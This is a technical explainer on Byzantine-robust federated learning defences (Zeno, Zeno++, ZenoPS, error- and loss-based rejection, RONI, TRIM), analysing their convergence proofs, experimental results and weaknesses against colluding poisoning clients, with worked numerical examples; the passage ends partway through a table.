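The mistake doesn't affect the ranking lemma, which compares scores on the batch the server drew and involves no expectation. The bound on the batch loss is also valid, because the mistake comes later in the proof. Whatever Byzantine clients send, the kept update at each rank scores at least as high on that batch as the honest update at the same rank would have.

It does not follow that the kept updates also do well on the true loss. Xie and colleagues call Byzantine updates harmless if they score as well as honest ones, but the lemma supports this only for the examples in the batch. The rate in Corollary 1 and the claim about one example both depend on the faulty step, as does a second corollary for clients with different data, whose proof reuses it.

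If the server could compute the true loss exactly, f_r and F would be the same and the step would be valid. With b = q, the rest of the proof would then hold as written. It is therefore reasonable to expect a similar guarantee for a large validation batch, with an extra error term that shrinks as the batch grows. The published theorem has no such term, so it cannot be used to calculate how many validation examples a server needs.

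### A repair that uses a fixed sample

Molodtsov and colleagues include an error term of this kind in the theorem for their method, which weights updates by how much they lower the loss on the server's data. The term, ζ(N), bounds the squared distance between the gradient of the loss on the server's N examples and the gradient of the true loss on the distribution they came from. It is of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors.

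Their limit holds at every point in a bounded region at once, with high probability. Zeno's proof doesn't account for the server using the sample to choose the new model, but this dependence no longer matters because the two gradients are close wherever in the region the model ends up. The ζ(N) term shrinks with more validation data but not with more rounds.

In the illustration with examples of 3 and −3, the two gradients differ by the average of the server's sample for every x. The expected square of that average is 9/N, which is 9 for one example and 0.09 for 100.

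The repair also requires the server to use the same sample in every round. The loss on a fixed sample is a single function, so its total decrease over all rounds cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss and the minimum. Zeno draws a new batch each round, and an update that lowers the loss on one batch may raise it on the next. This happens in the attack with two Byzantine clients, where the winning update brings the batch loss to zero in every round while the true loss stays at 9. The new theorem therefore covers the method of Molodtsov and colleagues but does not prove convergence for Zeno.

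The theorem for their first method assumes that the loss on the server's sample is convex, which is not true of neural networks, though a second method that searches for the best weights has a theorem without this condition. The order of 1/N also omits a factor of at least d, the number of parameters in the model. As a rough illustration, in their image experiments they trained ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, and the server held 500 examples, so d/N is about 22,000. This is far too large for the bound to be useful for that network. The theorem shows how the error should shrink as the server collects more data, but a server operator would still have to find a sufficient sample size by experiment.

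## How does Zeno++ judge updates that arrive one at a time?

Zeno ranks updates, so the server has to collect all m of them before it can discard any. In asynchronous training the server can't do this, because it applies each update as soon as it arrives. Xie and colleagues designed Zeno++ for this setting and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020. The server computes a gradient on its own validation data and accepts a client's update if it doesn't point too far away from that gradient.

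### Training without rounds

A synchronous server waits for every client, so each round takes as long as the slowest one. Suppose nine clients each need one minute to compute a gradient and a tenth client needs ten minutes. In ten minutes, a synchronous server receives 10 updates, while an asynchronous server receives 91 because each fast client fetches the new model and starts again as soon as it has sent an update.

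The drawback is staleness. While one client computes its gradient, updates from others move the model, so the gradient was computed for a model that the server no longer has. For example, with the loss x²/2 and a learning rate γ of 0.1, an honest client that fetches the model at x = 1 computes a gradient of 1. If the model has reached 0.04 by the time this gradient arrives, applying it moves the model to −0.06 and raises the loss from 0.0008 to 0.0018.

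A server that stores updates until it has enough to rank may receive most of them from one Byzantine client, because nothing limits how often each client sends. If nine honest clients each send one update a minute and a Byzantine client sends 20, the Byzantine client supplies 69% of the updates. A synchronous server can at least discard a second update sent under the same name in one round. In asynchronous training, fast clients have good reason to send more often than slow ones, and a Byzantine client can also fake its identity. Xie and colleagues therefore treat all clients as anonymous.

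Kardam, an earlier defence from *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), filters out suspicious updates and gives stale ones less weight. The server needs to know who sent each update, because it records how sharply each client's gradients change as the model changes and rejects updates for which this number is unusual. Kardam requires fewer than a third of the clients to be Byzantine and at least q + 1 honest updates in any run of 2q + 1, where q is the number of Byzantine clients. With one Byzantine client, at least two of any three consecutive updates must be honest, and that client can break this condition by sending updates quickly enough.

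### From a ranking to a threshold

Xie and colleagues first describe a simpler method, Zeno+, which keeps Zeno's exact descent score but compares it with a fixed threshold. The server accepts an update if its score is at least −γε, where the tolerance ε is zero or a small positive number. Unlike Zeno, which always takes a step, Zeno+ leaves the model unchanged if no update is good enough.

Zeno+ needs a lot of computation. For every update that arrives, the server draws a new validation batch, computes a gradient on it, and measures the loss before and after the proposed step. Xie and colleagues considered this impractical and did not test it.

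Zeno++ replaces the exact score with an estimate that the server can reuse for many updates. It works as follows:

1. The server draws n_s validation examples and computes the gradient of their average loss, v.
2. When an update arrives, the server rescales it to the same length as v. The result is g.
3. The server accepts the update if γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε. Otherwise it discards the update and waits for the next one.
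4. After accepting an update, the server moves the model from x to x − γg.
5. The server recomputes v on a new batch after every k accepted updates, or earlier if it is idle.

Here ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product of v and g, which the server computes by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For a short step, γ⟨v, g⟩ is close to the fall in validation loss that Zeno measures directly. In the example with loss x²/2, the gradient v at x = 1 is 1, so an update of 1 gives an estimated fall of 0.1, compared with a true fall of 0.095.

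The estimate treats the loss as a straight slope, so it is only reliable for short steps. An update of 19 would have an estimated fall in loss of 1.9, but it overshoots the minimum, so the true fall is again 0.095. The server would greatly overrate this update if it didn't rescale it from 19 to 1, which makes the step a sensible size. FLTrust, which weights updates by trust scores, also takes a reference direction and a length from a gradient that the server computes.

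Rescaling also makes some stale updates safer. In the staleness example, the server's own gradient at x = 0.04 is 0.04, so the server would shrink the stale gradient from 1 to 0.04. The model would then move to x = 0.036 instead of overshooting.

Rescaling also changes what the magnitude penalty does. Every rescaled update has the same length as v, so ρ‖g‖² is the same for all of them. The penalty no longer discourages large updates and only raises the threshold. Rescaling could also amplify noise, because it lengthens very short updates. If the model already fits an honest client's data well, that client's gradient is small and may be mostly noise.

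### The test as an angle

The acceptance test can be written as a condition on the angle between the update and v, although Xie and colleagues do not present it that way. The inner product of two vectors of length ‖v‖ is ‖v‖² times the cosine of the angle between them. Substituting this into the test and dividing by γ‖v‖² gives

cosine ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

A cosine of 1 means the update points in the same direction as v, 0 means it is perpendicular to v, and −1 means it points in the opposite direction. The table shows the condition under the settings from the paper's main experiments (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1). The values of ‖v‖² are illustrative. The last column is the estimated change in validation loss from the worst update the server would accept.

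| ‖v‖² | Lowest accepted cosine | Widest accepted angle | Step length | Worst accepted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 89° | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 90° | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.08 | 95° | 0.10 | +0.008 |
| 0.2 | −0.48 | 119° | 0.045 | +0.0096 |
| 0.098 | −1 | 180° | 0.031 | +0.0098 |

When the validation gradient is large, the server accepts an update only if it points at least slightly in the same direction. The test weakens as the gradient shrinks, and once ‖v‖² falls below about 0.098, the server accepts an update in any direction, including an exactly reversed gradient. This is most likely late in training, when gradients tend to be smaller.

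The steps are short by then, and the estimated rise in loss from one accepted update cannot exceed γε, which is 0.01 here. A Byzantine client can send many updates in a row, but as they move the model away from the minimum, the gradient grows and the test becomes stricter again. With the loss x²/2, for example, ‖v‖² is x², so reversed gradients pass only while x is within about 0.313 of the minimum. If the server recomputed v after every step, the last reversed update to pass could move the model to about 0.34, where the loss is 0.06. An old validation gradient lets the client move the model farther. If the server kept the same v for ten steps, the client could add ten steps of 0.031 before the test became stricter, and the model could reach about 0.63, where the loss is 0.2.

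The angle form also shows how the test treats random noise. In a model with a million parameters, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to v, with a cosine typically around ±0.001. At these settings, noise usually passes when ‖v‖² is below about 5 and usually fails when ‖v‖² is 10 or more. A small change in ρ or ε can therefore switch the server between accepting nearly all random updates and accepting nearly none.

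### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Xie and colleagues give a theorem for losses that need not be convex. It makes these assumptions:

- The true loss F and the validation loss are both smooth, with constant L.
- The squared lengths of the true gradient and the validation gradient never exceed V₁.
- The squared length of the validation gradient never falls below V₂, which is greater than zero.
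- The average squared distance between the validation gradient and the true gradient, for the same model, is at most V₃.
- The validation gradient v is never more than k accepted updates old.

There is no limit on the number of Byzantine clients or on how stale client updates can be. If γ is smaller than both 1 and 1/L, and ρ is at least α√γV₁/V₂ for some positive number α, then the average of E‖∇F(x)‖² over T accepted updates is at most

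[F(x₀) − F(x\*)]/(α√γT) + (√γ/α) × O(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε)

The first part depends on the difference in loss between the starting model x₀ and the best model x\*, and shrinks as the server accepts more updates.

The second part does not shrink with T, and each of its terms has a different source. The k²V₁ term mostly reflects the age of v, because a larger k lets the model move further from the point where the server computed v. V₃ covers the difference between the validation gradient and the true gradient. A larger validation batch reduces the random part of this difference, but not the part caused by validation data that differs from the data the model is meant to learn. The ε term is the harm from updates that pass only because of the tolerance.

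The requirement that v stays away from zero is awkward because gradients should shrink as the model improves. Xie and colleagues need it because the server cannot rescale an update to zero length or compare its direction with that of a zero gradient. They suggest adding examples to the batch until the gradient is non-zero. The test can then run, but V₂ could still be very small, which would make the ratio V₁/V₂ in the condition on ρ very large.

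The Zeno++ proof avoids the error in Zeno's proof, where Xie and colleagues treated the chosen updates as if they did not depend on the validation batch. For Zeno++, they count the full difference between the validation gradient and the true gradient against every accepted update, so the proof holds whichever updates the test accepts.

However, the bound is too loose to explain why Zeno++ works. The condition on ρ means that √γ/α is at least (γ/ρ)(V₁/V₂), which is at least 50 at the settings from the main experiments. The O notation hides a V₁/2 term in the proof, so the whole bound is at least 25V₁. But the theorem already assumes that the squared gradient never exceeds V₁. The V₁/2 term comes from a rough inequality that a more careful proof could probably improve, so the looseness is a weakness of the analysis and not necessarily of the method.

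A smaller learning rate does not solve the problem. A corollary in the ICML version sets γ to 1/(LT) and states that the bound then falls as O(1/(α√T)). But for a fixed α, the condition on ρ makes ρ/γ grow with √T, and no update can pass once ρ/γ is greater than 1 + ε/‖v‖². For example, if L = 1, V₁ = V₂, α = 0.1, ε = 0 and T = 10,000, then γ is 0.0001 and ρ is at least 0.001. The server would therefore require a cosine of at least 10, which is impossible. If α shrinks with √γ instead, updates can pass, but the bound no longer falls with T.

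Xie and colleagues dropped this corollary from the latest revision of the paper. They also state that T counts only accepted updates and that they have no theory of how many updates will pass. The theorem would still hold if the server had to discard a thousand updates for each one it accepted, so experiments have to show whether Zeno++ trains models at a useful pace.

### Tests on images and text

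Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 images, using a network with four convolutional and two dense layers. They set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images as the server's validation set and split the rest at random among 10 clients, so all the data came from the same distribution. Clients and server both computed gradients on batches of 128 images, and the server refreshed v every 10 accepted updates. To simulate staleness, they delayed each update randomly by between zero and a maximum of 5, 10 or 15. They ran each experiment ten times, for 200 passes through the training data.

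In the main attack, 4 or 8 of the 10 clients multiplied their gradient by −10 before sending it. The table gives the percentage of honest updates that each method rejected.

| Byzantine clients | Maximum delay | False rejections, Zeno++ | False rejections, Kardam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 47.4% | 80.6% |
| 0 | 10 | 49.4% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 47.9% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 15 | 56.7% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 5 | 52.7% | 99.7% |
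| 8 | 15 | 60.5% | 99.8% |

With no attack, Zeno++ converged slightly more slowly than plain asynchronous training, which accepts every update. With 4 Byzantine clients, it was slightly slower than plain training without an attack. With 8, it slowed further but made reasonable progress, while plain training and Kardam failed.

Kardam caught all the Byzantine updates, as Damaskinos and colleagues had reported, but it also rejected almost all the honest ones. The comparison under attack puts Kardam at a disadvantage, because 4 of the 10 clients are Byzantine, more than the third it allows, and the random order of arrival can break its condition on consecutive updates. But Kardam still rejected more than 80% of honest updates in the fairer runs without an attack, so Byzantine clients cannot fully explain these rejections.

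The attack was also milder for Zeno++ than it looks, because the server rescales every update, so multiplying a gradient by −10 has the same effect as multiplying it by −1. If all clients send equally often, rescaling alone might have coped with 4 Byzantine clients, for the same reason that the plain mean coped with reversed gradients in the Zeno experiments. With 8 Byzantine clients, the reversed gradients would outweigh the honest ones, so the acceptance test must have protected the model. Xie and colleagues do not report a run with rescaling alone, which would have separated the two effects.

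### Why Zeno++ rejected half the honest updates

At these settings, the lowest accepted cosine is never above 0.02, so every honest update that the server rejected was nearly perpendicular to v or pointed away from it. Two gradients computed on different sets of 128 images can easily differ this much in direction when noise makes up most of their length. Both gradients could also be out of date, which fits the fact that false rejections rose with the maximum delay.

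Some of these rejections may have been useful, since a stale honest gradient can raise the loss. But the server also loses some of the benefit of averaging, which can cancel the errors in noisy gradients.

The same disagreement lets some Byzantine updates through. If an honest gradient has a cosine of −0.05 with v, the server might reject it, but the reversed gradient has a cosine of +0.05 and always passes at these settings. Xie and colleagues write that Zeno++ filters out most of the harmful updates, but they don't report a false acceptance rate to compare with the false rejections.

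Rejecting half the honest updates does not necessarily double the training time. When most clients were honest, Zeno++ was only slightly slower than plain training, and that comparison counted every update the server received, including those it rejected. Losing honest updates matters more when they are scarce. With 8 Byzantine clients and a maximum delay of 15, about 20 of every 100 updates would be honest if all clients sent equally often, and only about 8 of those 20 would pass.

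Zeno++ rejected a much smaller share of honest updates in a second test, in which Xie and colleagues trained a small language model with one recurrent layer on WikiText-2, a collection of over 2 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) from Wikipedia. Zeno++ rejected 10.1% of honest updates whether 0, 4 or 6 of the 10 clients reversed their gradients, while Kardam rejected 99.9%. With no attack, Zeno++ converged as fast as plain asynchronous training.

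Xie and colleagues link the lower rate to the shorter delays and fewer Byzantine clients in this experiment, but these cannot be the main reason, because Zeno++ rejected 49.4% of honest updates on CIFAR-10 with the same maximum delay of 10 and no Byzantine clients. The task and settings were also very different. The text experiment used a learning rate of 20, with ρ = 10 and ε = 2, so the lowest accepted cosine was 0.5 − 2/‖v‖². This threshold is far stricter than the CIFAR-10 one when v is long, but every direction passes once ‖v‖² falls below about 1.3. Without knowing the length of v, we cannot tell whether the text gradients agreed better or the acceptance test was easier to pass.

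### Is the server just training on its own data?

Zeno++ favours updates that agree with the server's gradient, so Xie and colleagues tested whether it was only training indirectly on the validation set. Their server-only baseline ignored all clients and trained the model directly on the 2,500 validation images. Even with the learning rate that gave its best results, the baseline performed badly on both the training and the test images. Zeno++ did much better, even under attack.

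The model therefore learned something from the clients' data that it could not have learned from the server's data. The validation set was good enough to judge updates but too small to train on. Under attack, Kardam did worse than the baseline trained only on the server's data.

The baseline does not rule out that the server's data influences what the model learns. A stricter test accepts fewer updates, and these agree more closely with the validation data. In a later experiment, Xie and colleagues made the threshold so strict that only 16% of updates passed, and accuracy dropped close to that of a model trained on validation data alone.

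### A version for local training and compressed updates

That experiment used ZenoPS, the 2022 system for clients that take several local steps. Clients can also compress their updates to save bandwidth. Each client stores what compression left out and adds it to the model it fetches for the next round of local training. A separate process called the validator, which can run on the same machine as the server, tests the updates and passes on the ones it approves.

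The reference v is now the change in the validator's own parameters after the same number of local steps, H, on clean data. If u is the change that a client sends, the validator accepts it when

⟨u, v⟩ ≥ ρ‖v‖² + ε

and the squared length of u is no more than a fixed multiple of that of v. Alternatively, the validator can shorten an update that is too long instead of rejecting it. It no longer lengthens short updates, so a client that sends a small change has only a small effect on the model.

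ρ and ε also work differently here. The tolerance ε is now on the other side of the inequality, so raising it makes the test stricter, whereas in Zeno++ it makes the test more lenient. Xie and colleagues set ε to zero in their experiments, so an update as long as v passes if the cosine is at least ρ. Unlike the Zeno++ test, this condition doesn't weaken as v gets shorter.

They trained ResNet-20, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10 with H = 8. A simulated fault replaced each client's message with a reversed or random update 20% of the time. In asynchronous training with 8 clients, ZenoPS converged about as well under attack as without one, while the same system without validation did much worse. This test was milder than the one with 8 Byzantine clients out of 10, because four out of five messages were honest.

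Xie and colleagues recommend setting ρ to a negative value close to zero, so that updates pointing very slightly away from v can pass. In one synchronous run with ρ = −0.001, the validators approved 52.8% of all updates. About 80% of the updates were honest, so the validators must have rejected at least a third of the honest ones, even without the extra staleness of asynchronous training.

The theory does not cover these recommended settings. The error bounds for ZenoPS require a positive ρ. The proof that accepted updates point in a useful direction on average requires ε to be large enough to cover both sampling noise and any mismatch between the validation data and the clients' data. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a larger ρ gives a smaller error bound but leaves the server with fewer updates to learn from.

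## How do error-rate and loss-based rejection work?

Zeno and Zeno++ test each update by itself. To defend against their own model poisoning attack, Fang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2020) proposed instead that the server build the global model with and without one client's update and compare the two on clean data. They based this test on RONI and TRIM, which screen training examples.

### RONI and TRIM

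RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) comes from spam filtering. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied attackers who send emails that a spam filter later learns from. In their dictionary attack, the emails contain so many ordinary words that the filter starts to treat legitimate mail as spam.

To check one email, the defender draws a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from the existing mail, then trains the filter once on the 20 messages and once with the extra email added. The defender counts how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong, and after five repetitions with new samples, discards the email if the average increase in errors is large. The training set is presumably so small because one email can noticeably change a filter trained on 20 messages but would barely affect one trained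 on 10,000.

In a preliminary test, RONI caught every dictionary-attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 extra mistakes. RONI failed against attacks designed to block one particular future email, because they harmed a message that was not in the validation set.

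Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, tested RONI on linear regression, where the attacker adds many poisoned points that look much like the real data. In one comparison, the error with RONI was 18.11% higher than with no defence. They explain that RONI only identifies points that individually have a large impact.

Their own method, TRIM, looks for a set of points that a model fits well instead of testing each point separately. The defender has to know the number of clean points, n. TRIM first fits a model to n points chosen at random. It then keeps the n points that this model fits best, fits a new model to those, and repeats until the loss stops changing. Some poisoned points may remain, but only if they are close enough to the clean data to do little harm. In tests on three datasets, the error stayed within 1% of the error of a model trained on clean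 data.

TRIM's success depends on a good estimate of n. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that the error rose if the defender assumed too few poisoned points, because TRIM left some in, and also if the defender assumed too many, because it removed good data.

### The test with and without each client

A federated server never sees the clients' training examples, so Fang and colleagues apply the idea to client models. In their version, each client sends its model parameters after local training, which they note is equivalent to sending gradients for the aggregation rules they study. Each round has five steps:

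1. The server combines all m client models with its usual aggregation rule, such as the trimmed mean or Krum. The result is model A.
2. For each client in turn, the server leaves out that client's model and applies the same rule to the rest. The result is model B.
3. The server tests A and B on its validation set and subtracts B's result from A's. The difference is the client's leave-one-out impact, and it is positive if including the client makes the global model worse.
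4. The server removes the c clients with the largest impact. Here c is an upper limit on the number of Byzantine clients, which the server must know.
5. The server applies the aggregation rule to the remaining models to get the new global model.

Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) measures the share of validation examples that the model gets wrong. Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) measures the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. A third version, Union, removes every client that either test would remove. Since each test removes c clients, Union removes between c and 2c.

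Fang and colleagues say that TRIM inspired LFR, but LFR is more like RONI. It takes its use of loss from TRIM but tests one client at a time against all the others. Unlike TRIM, it does not refit the model and choose again, so it does not search for a good group of clients.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its validation loss is w²/2. Eight honest clients send 0, which minimizes the loss, and two Byzantine clients send 5. The server uses the mean.

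| Client left out | Mean of the rest | Loss | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | |
| A Byzantine client | 0.556 | 0.154 | +0.346 |
| An honest client | 1.111 | 0.617 | −0.117 |

With c = 2, LFR removes both Byzantine clients and the mean returns to 0.

If the server uses the median instead, the global model is 0 with all ten clients and remains 0 when any one is left out. Every client's impact is therefore zero, so the server cannot use the impacts to distinguish the values of 5 from the values of 0. This does no harm here, because the two bad values don't affect the median. But the server still has to remove two clients, and Fang and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties, so it may well discard two honest ones. In a real model, leaving out one client usually moves the median slightly, so the impacts would be small rather than zero.

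### How the question differs from Zeno's

Zeno scores each client's update on its own. A leave-one-out test instead measures how much a client's update changes the combined model, so its result depends on the aggregation rule and the other clients' updates.

This can help an honest client with unusual data. Suppose the server uses the same loss and takes the mean of the models, and three honest clients send 1, 1 and −2. The mean is 0, which is optimal. Judged alone, −2 is the worst of the three, with a loss of 2 against 0.5 for each of the others, so a server that ranked models individually would discard it first. But without it the mean would be 1, so its impact is −0.5, compared with −0.125 for each of the others. LFR would therefore rank −2 as the most useful model in the round.

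The same dependence on other clients is a weakness when some of them collude. In the median example, a server that tested each model alone would have measured a loss of 12.5 for the values of 5 and spotted them immediately.

### What happened in the experiments

Fang and colleagues tested the three defences on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a logistic regression classifier. Of the 100 clients, 20 were Byzantine, and they gave the server the correct value of c. The data was moderately non-IID, with half of the images of each digit going to one group of ten clients and the rest shared among the other groups. Clients took one training step per round for 500 rounds, and the results are averages over 50 trials.

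The attacker saw only the data and models of the clients it controlled. In each round, it chose updates that would push the global model away from the direction of honest training, and it tailored them to a particular aggregation rule. The table gives the share of test images that the final model misclassified, and its second column names the rule the attacker targeted.

| Server's rule | Attack designed for | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | ERR | LFR | Union |
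|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

LFR completely undid the attack designed for the trimmed mean, whether the server used the trimmed mean or the median. No defence did well against the attack designed for Krum. When the server used Krum, the model misclassified almost half the images even with Union. When the server used the trimmed mean or the median, all three defences made the error higher than having no defence.

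Small differences in the table may not mean much. The paper reports an error of 0.23 for the undefended trimmed mean in this table, but 0.25 in another experiment that appears to use the same attack. ERR's improvement from 0.23 to 0.21 is no larger than that gap, so it may not be a real effect. The rise from 0.17 to 0.21 for the median is more likely to be real, because the two reported values for the undefended median differ by only 0.01.

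The server also had favourable validation data. Its 100 images were a random sample of the test images, so they came from the same distribution on which the experimenters measured success.

With no attack, discarding 20 honest clients in every round left the final error unchanged to two decimal places for all three rules. The paper does not report how quickly the models reached that error, but it warns that the defences make the global model slower to learn and to adapt to new data, because the server may mistake clients with new data for malicious ones.

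### Why loss works better than error rate

Fang and colleagues observe that LFR performs as well as ERR or much better, but they do not explain why. A likely reason is that leaving out one client in 100 changes the global model too little to affect the error rate. If the model's probability for the correct digit falls from 0.60 to 0.59, the loss on that image rises by about 0.017, while the error rate probably stays the same.

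The illustration with the mean shows how this can hide an attack. Suppose the model gets every validation example wrong whenever w is above 0.5. Removing one of the Byzantine clients lowers w from 1 to 0.556, which is much better, but every answer is still wrong. ERR therefore gives all ten clients an impact of zero, although LFR can easily tell the Byzantine clients from the others.

When many clients tie, ERR chooses between them more or less arbitrarily. If it removed 20 of the 100 clients at random, about 4 would be Byzantine and 16 honest, and a fifth of the remaining clients would still be Byzantine. This would explain why ERR made almost no difference to the attack on the trimmed mean.

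LFR's success with the trimmed mean probably also depends on how that attack works. Suppose eight honest clients send −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 for one parameter, and two Byzantine clients both send −8. The best value is 0, which is also the honest average. The server drops the two lowest and two highest values and averages the rest, which gives −2. Trimming removes both Byzantine values, but they still lower the result because the server drops them in place of low honest values, while it still drops the two highest honest values.

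If the server leaves out one Byzantine client, the result improves from −2 to −1. Leaving out an honest client gives between −1 and −3, with an average of −2.25. So on this parameter alone, the honest client at −7 looks as harmful as the Byzantine ones. But in a model with thousands of parameters, an honest client that is lowest on one will be in the middle or near the top on others, while the Byzantine clients push the wrong way on all of them. The Byzantine clients' small effects add up in the loss, even if none is large enough to change many answers.

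### How colluding clients hide one another

A leave-one-out test removes one client and keeps its accomplices. If the accomplices can do the same damage alone, the removed client's impact is close to zero. Jagielski and colleagues found this weakness in RONI, where each poisoned point had too little impact by itself to stand out.

Krum makes the problem much worse because it uses a single client's model as the global model. If several Byzantine clients send nearly identical models and Krum picks one, it can pick another when the server leaves that one out. This explanation fits the poor performance of ERR and LFR with Krum, though Fang and colleagues do not analyse their results this way.

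For example, suppose there are ten clients and the loss is again w²/2. Seven honest clients send −4, −3, −1, 0, 1, 3 and 4, and three Byzantine clients all send 2. With c = 3, Krum compares each model with its five nearest neighbours, or four when one client is missing. It picks 2 because each of the three copies has two neighbours at distance zero.

| Client left out | Krum's choice | Loss | Impact |
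|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | |
| Any Byzantine client | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The honest client at 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| The honest client at 1 | 3 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| Any other honest client | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The honest client at 3 gets the highest impact because removing it takes away one of the three copies' close neighbours, which makes Krum switch to 1. LFR would therefore discard an honest client first. It would then have to discard two more from the eight clients tied at zero, so at least one Byzantine model would remain however it broke the tie.

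The validation loss is exact in this example, so a larger validation set would not help. The server could avoid the problem by testing each model alone or by leaving out whole groups of similar models. *FedGT* uses overlapping groups in a related way.

With Krum, Union did better than ERR or LFR alone, perhaps because two lists caught more Byzantine clients than one. It may have discarded up to 40 of the 100 clients, and the error was still more than three times as high as without an attack.

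### How a defence can make the model worse

All three defences always remove at least c clients. If the ranking is wrong, the removed clients are honest, and Fang and colleagues say this is why adding a defence sometimes raised the error.

Removing honest clients deprives the model of what it could have learned from their data. It also raises the Byzantine share of the remaining clients, which can weaken the aggregation rule applied after the filter. If all 20 of the removed clients were honest, for instance, the Byzantine share would grow from 20% to 25%. With Union, the worst case is 40 honest clients removed and a Byzantine share of 33%.

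The results for the median suggest that ERR did worse than random removal. Random removal would leave the Byzantine share at about 20%, and removing 20 honest clients did no visible harm when there was no attack, so the error should have stayed near 0.19 and 0.17, but it rose to 0.25 and 0.21. ERR may have tended to remove honest clients, much as LFR does in the illustration with Krum, but the paper does not report which clients the server removed.

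### Later tests and other versions

Several later papers use ERR or LFR as a baseline, but not always in the original form. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes LFR as one of the stronger defences against poisoning. In its version, the server ranks clients by the loss of each client's model on the validation set and removes 40% every round. On CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data and no attack, this reduced accuracy very slightly compared with methods that remove no clients.

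*Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) similarly describes ERR as rejecting any client model with an abnormal error rate on clean data. It reports that ERR detected malicious models effectively, and uses it as a benchmark for a new defence that needs no clean data. *Security-Preserving Federated Learning via Byzantine-Sensitive Triplet Distance* (2022) keeps the comparison with and without each client, but only for the trimmed mean, on the grounds that the comparison works better with the trimmed mean than with Krum.

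*Beyond Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes a changed version of Union in which the server rejects an update only if both its error rate and its loss are abnormal. The original rejects an update if either is abnormal. If each test flags c clients, the original can discard up to 2c clients, while the changed version can discard at most c, and often fewer. The changed version would reject fewer honest clients but let more Byzantine ones through.

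These differences make it hard to combine the results. A server that scores each client's model alone is closer to Zeno without the magnitude penalty, and colluding clients cannot hide one another from it by sending copies of the same update. Good results for that version are therefore weak evidence that Fang and colleagues' leave-one-out test works.

Both versions require a lot of computation. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) found that testing every client's update on the server took far more time and memory than the other defences it compared. In the MNIST experiment, leave-one-out scoring aggregates updates into 101 global models per round and runs each on 100 images, for a total of 10,100 image evaluations. The 100 clients together trained on only 3,200 images per round, although training on an image takes more work than evaluating it. Scoring each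 client's model alone avoids the repeated aggregation.

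## How much validation data does a reliable score need?

Xie and colleagues' conclusion that Zeno could score updates on a single validation example rests on the faulty step in their proof. In practice, the number of examples a server needs depends on the size of the whole validation set and the size of the batch it uses for one scoring step. For Zeno++, Xie and colleagues held 2,500 images and drew 128 at a time. Fang and colleagues held 100 images and used all of them in every round.

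A larger validation batch makes a single score depend less on which examples the server happens to draw. The whole validation set can also differ by chance from the data it is supposed to represent. This difference tends to shrink as the set grows, but drawing more batches from the same set doesn't remove it.

### How noise falls as the batch grows

An update usually lowers the loss on some examples and raises it on others. The server averages these changes over the batch, and the average varies from batch to batch. If the change on a single example has standard deviation s, the average over n independent examples has standard deviation s/√n, so the server needs four times as many examples to halve the noise.

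Suppose an honest update lowers the loss by 0.01 per example on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples. With 4 examples, the standard error of the average is 0.05, five times the true improvement, and the update appears harmful about 42% of the time. This falls to 16% with 100 examples and to less than 0.1% with 1,000. These percentages assume normally distributed errors, which is only a rough approximation for 4 examples. An update that raises the loss by 0.01, with the same spread, would appear helpful equally often.

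The chance of error depends on the ratio of the average change to its spread across examples. A smaller learning rate hardly affects this ratio, because for short steps both quantities shrink in proportion. But the ratio tends to fall as training goes on, because the average gradient shrinks while the gradients of individual examples still differ.

This can happen quickly in the earlier example, where each clean example z is 3 or −3 and the loss is (x − z)²/2. To keep the chance of misjudging an honest update at 16%, the server needs about 10 validation examples when the model is at x = 1 and about 1,000 when it is at x = 0.1. A batch that works well at the start of training may be far too small near the end. The server can check for this by calculating the average and spread of the changes in loss on each example, which it knows.

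### Why a ranking copes better with small batches

A score that is wrong 42% of the time can still move the model in the right direction. Suppose 8 of 20 clients reverse the honest gradient g, the other 12 send g, and Zeno discards 8 updates. For short steps, a reversed update changes the loss by the same amount as an honest one, with the opposite sign. If the score ranks the honest updates higher, the server keeps all 12, which average g. If it ranks the reversed updates higher, the server keeps all 8 of them and 4 honest ones, which average −g/3. Correct rankings are slightly more common and move the model further, so training makes progress overall.

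The table extends this example, with the same average change of 0.01 and standard deviation of 0.1. The last two columns give the average update over many rounds as a multiple of g. In the last column, 12 clients reverse their gradients and Zeno discards 12 updates.

| Validation examples | Chance of a wrong judgement | Average update, 8 of 20 reversed | Average update, 12 of 20 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
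| 1 | 46% | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.44 | 0.16 |
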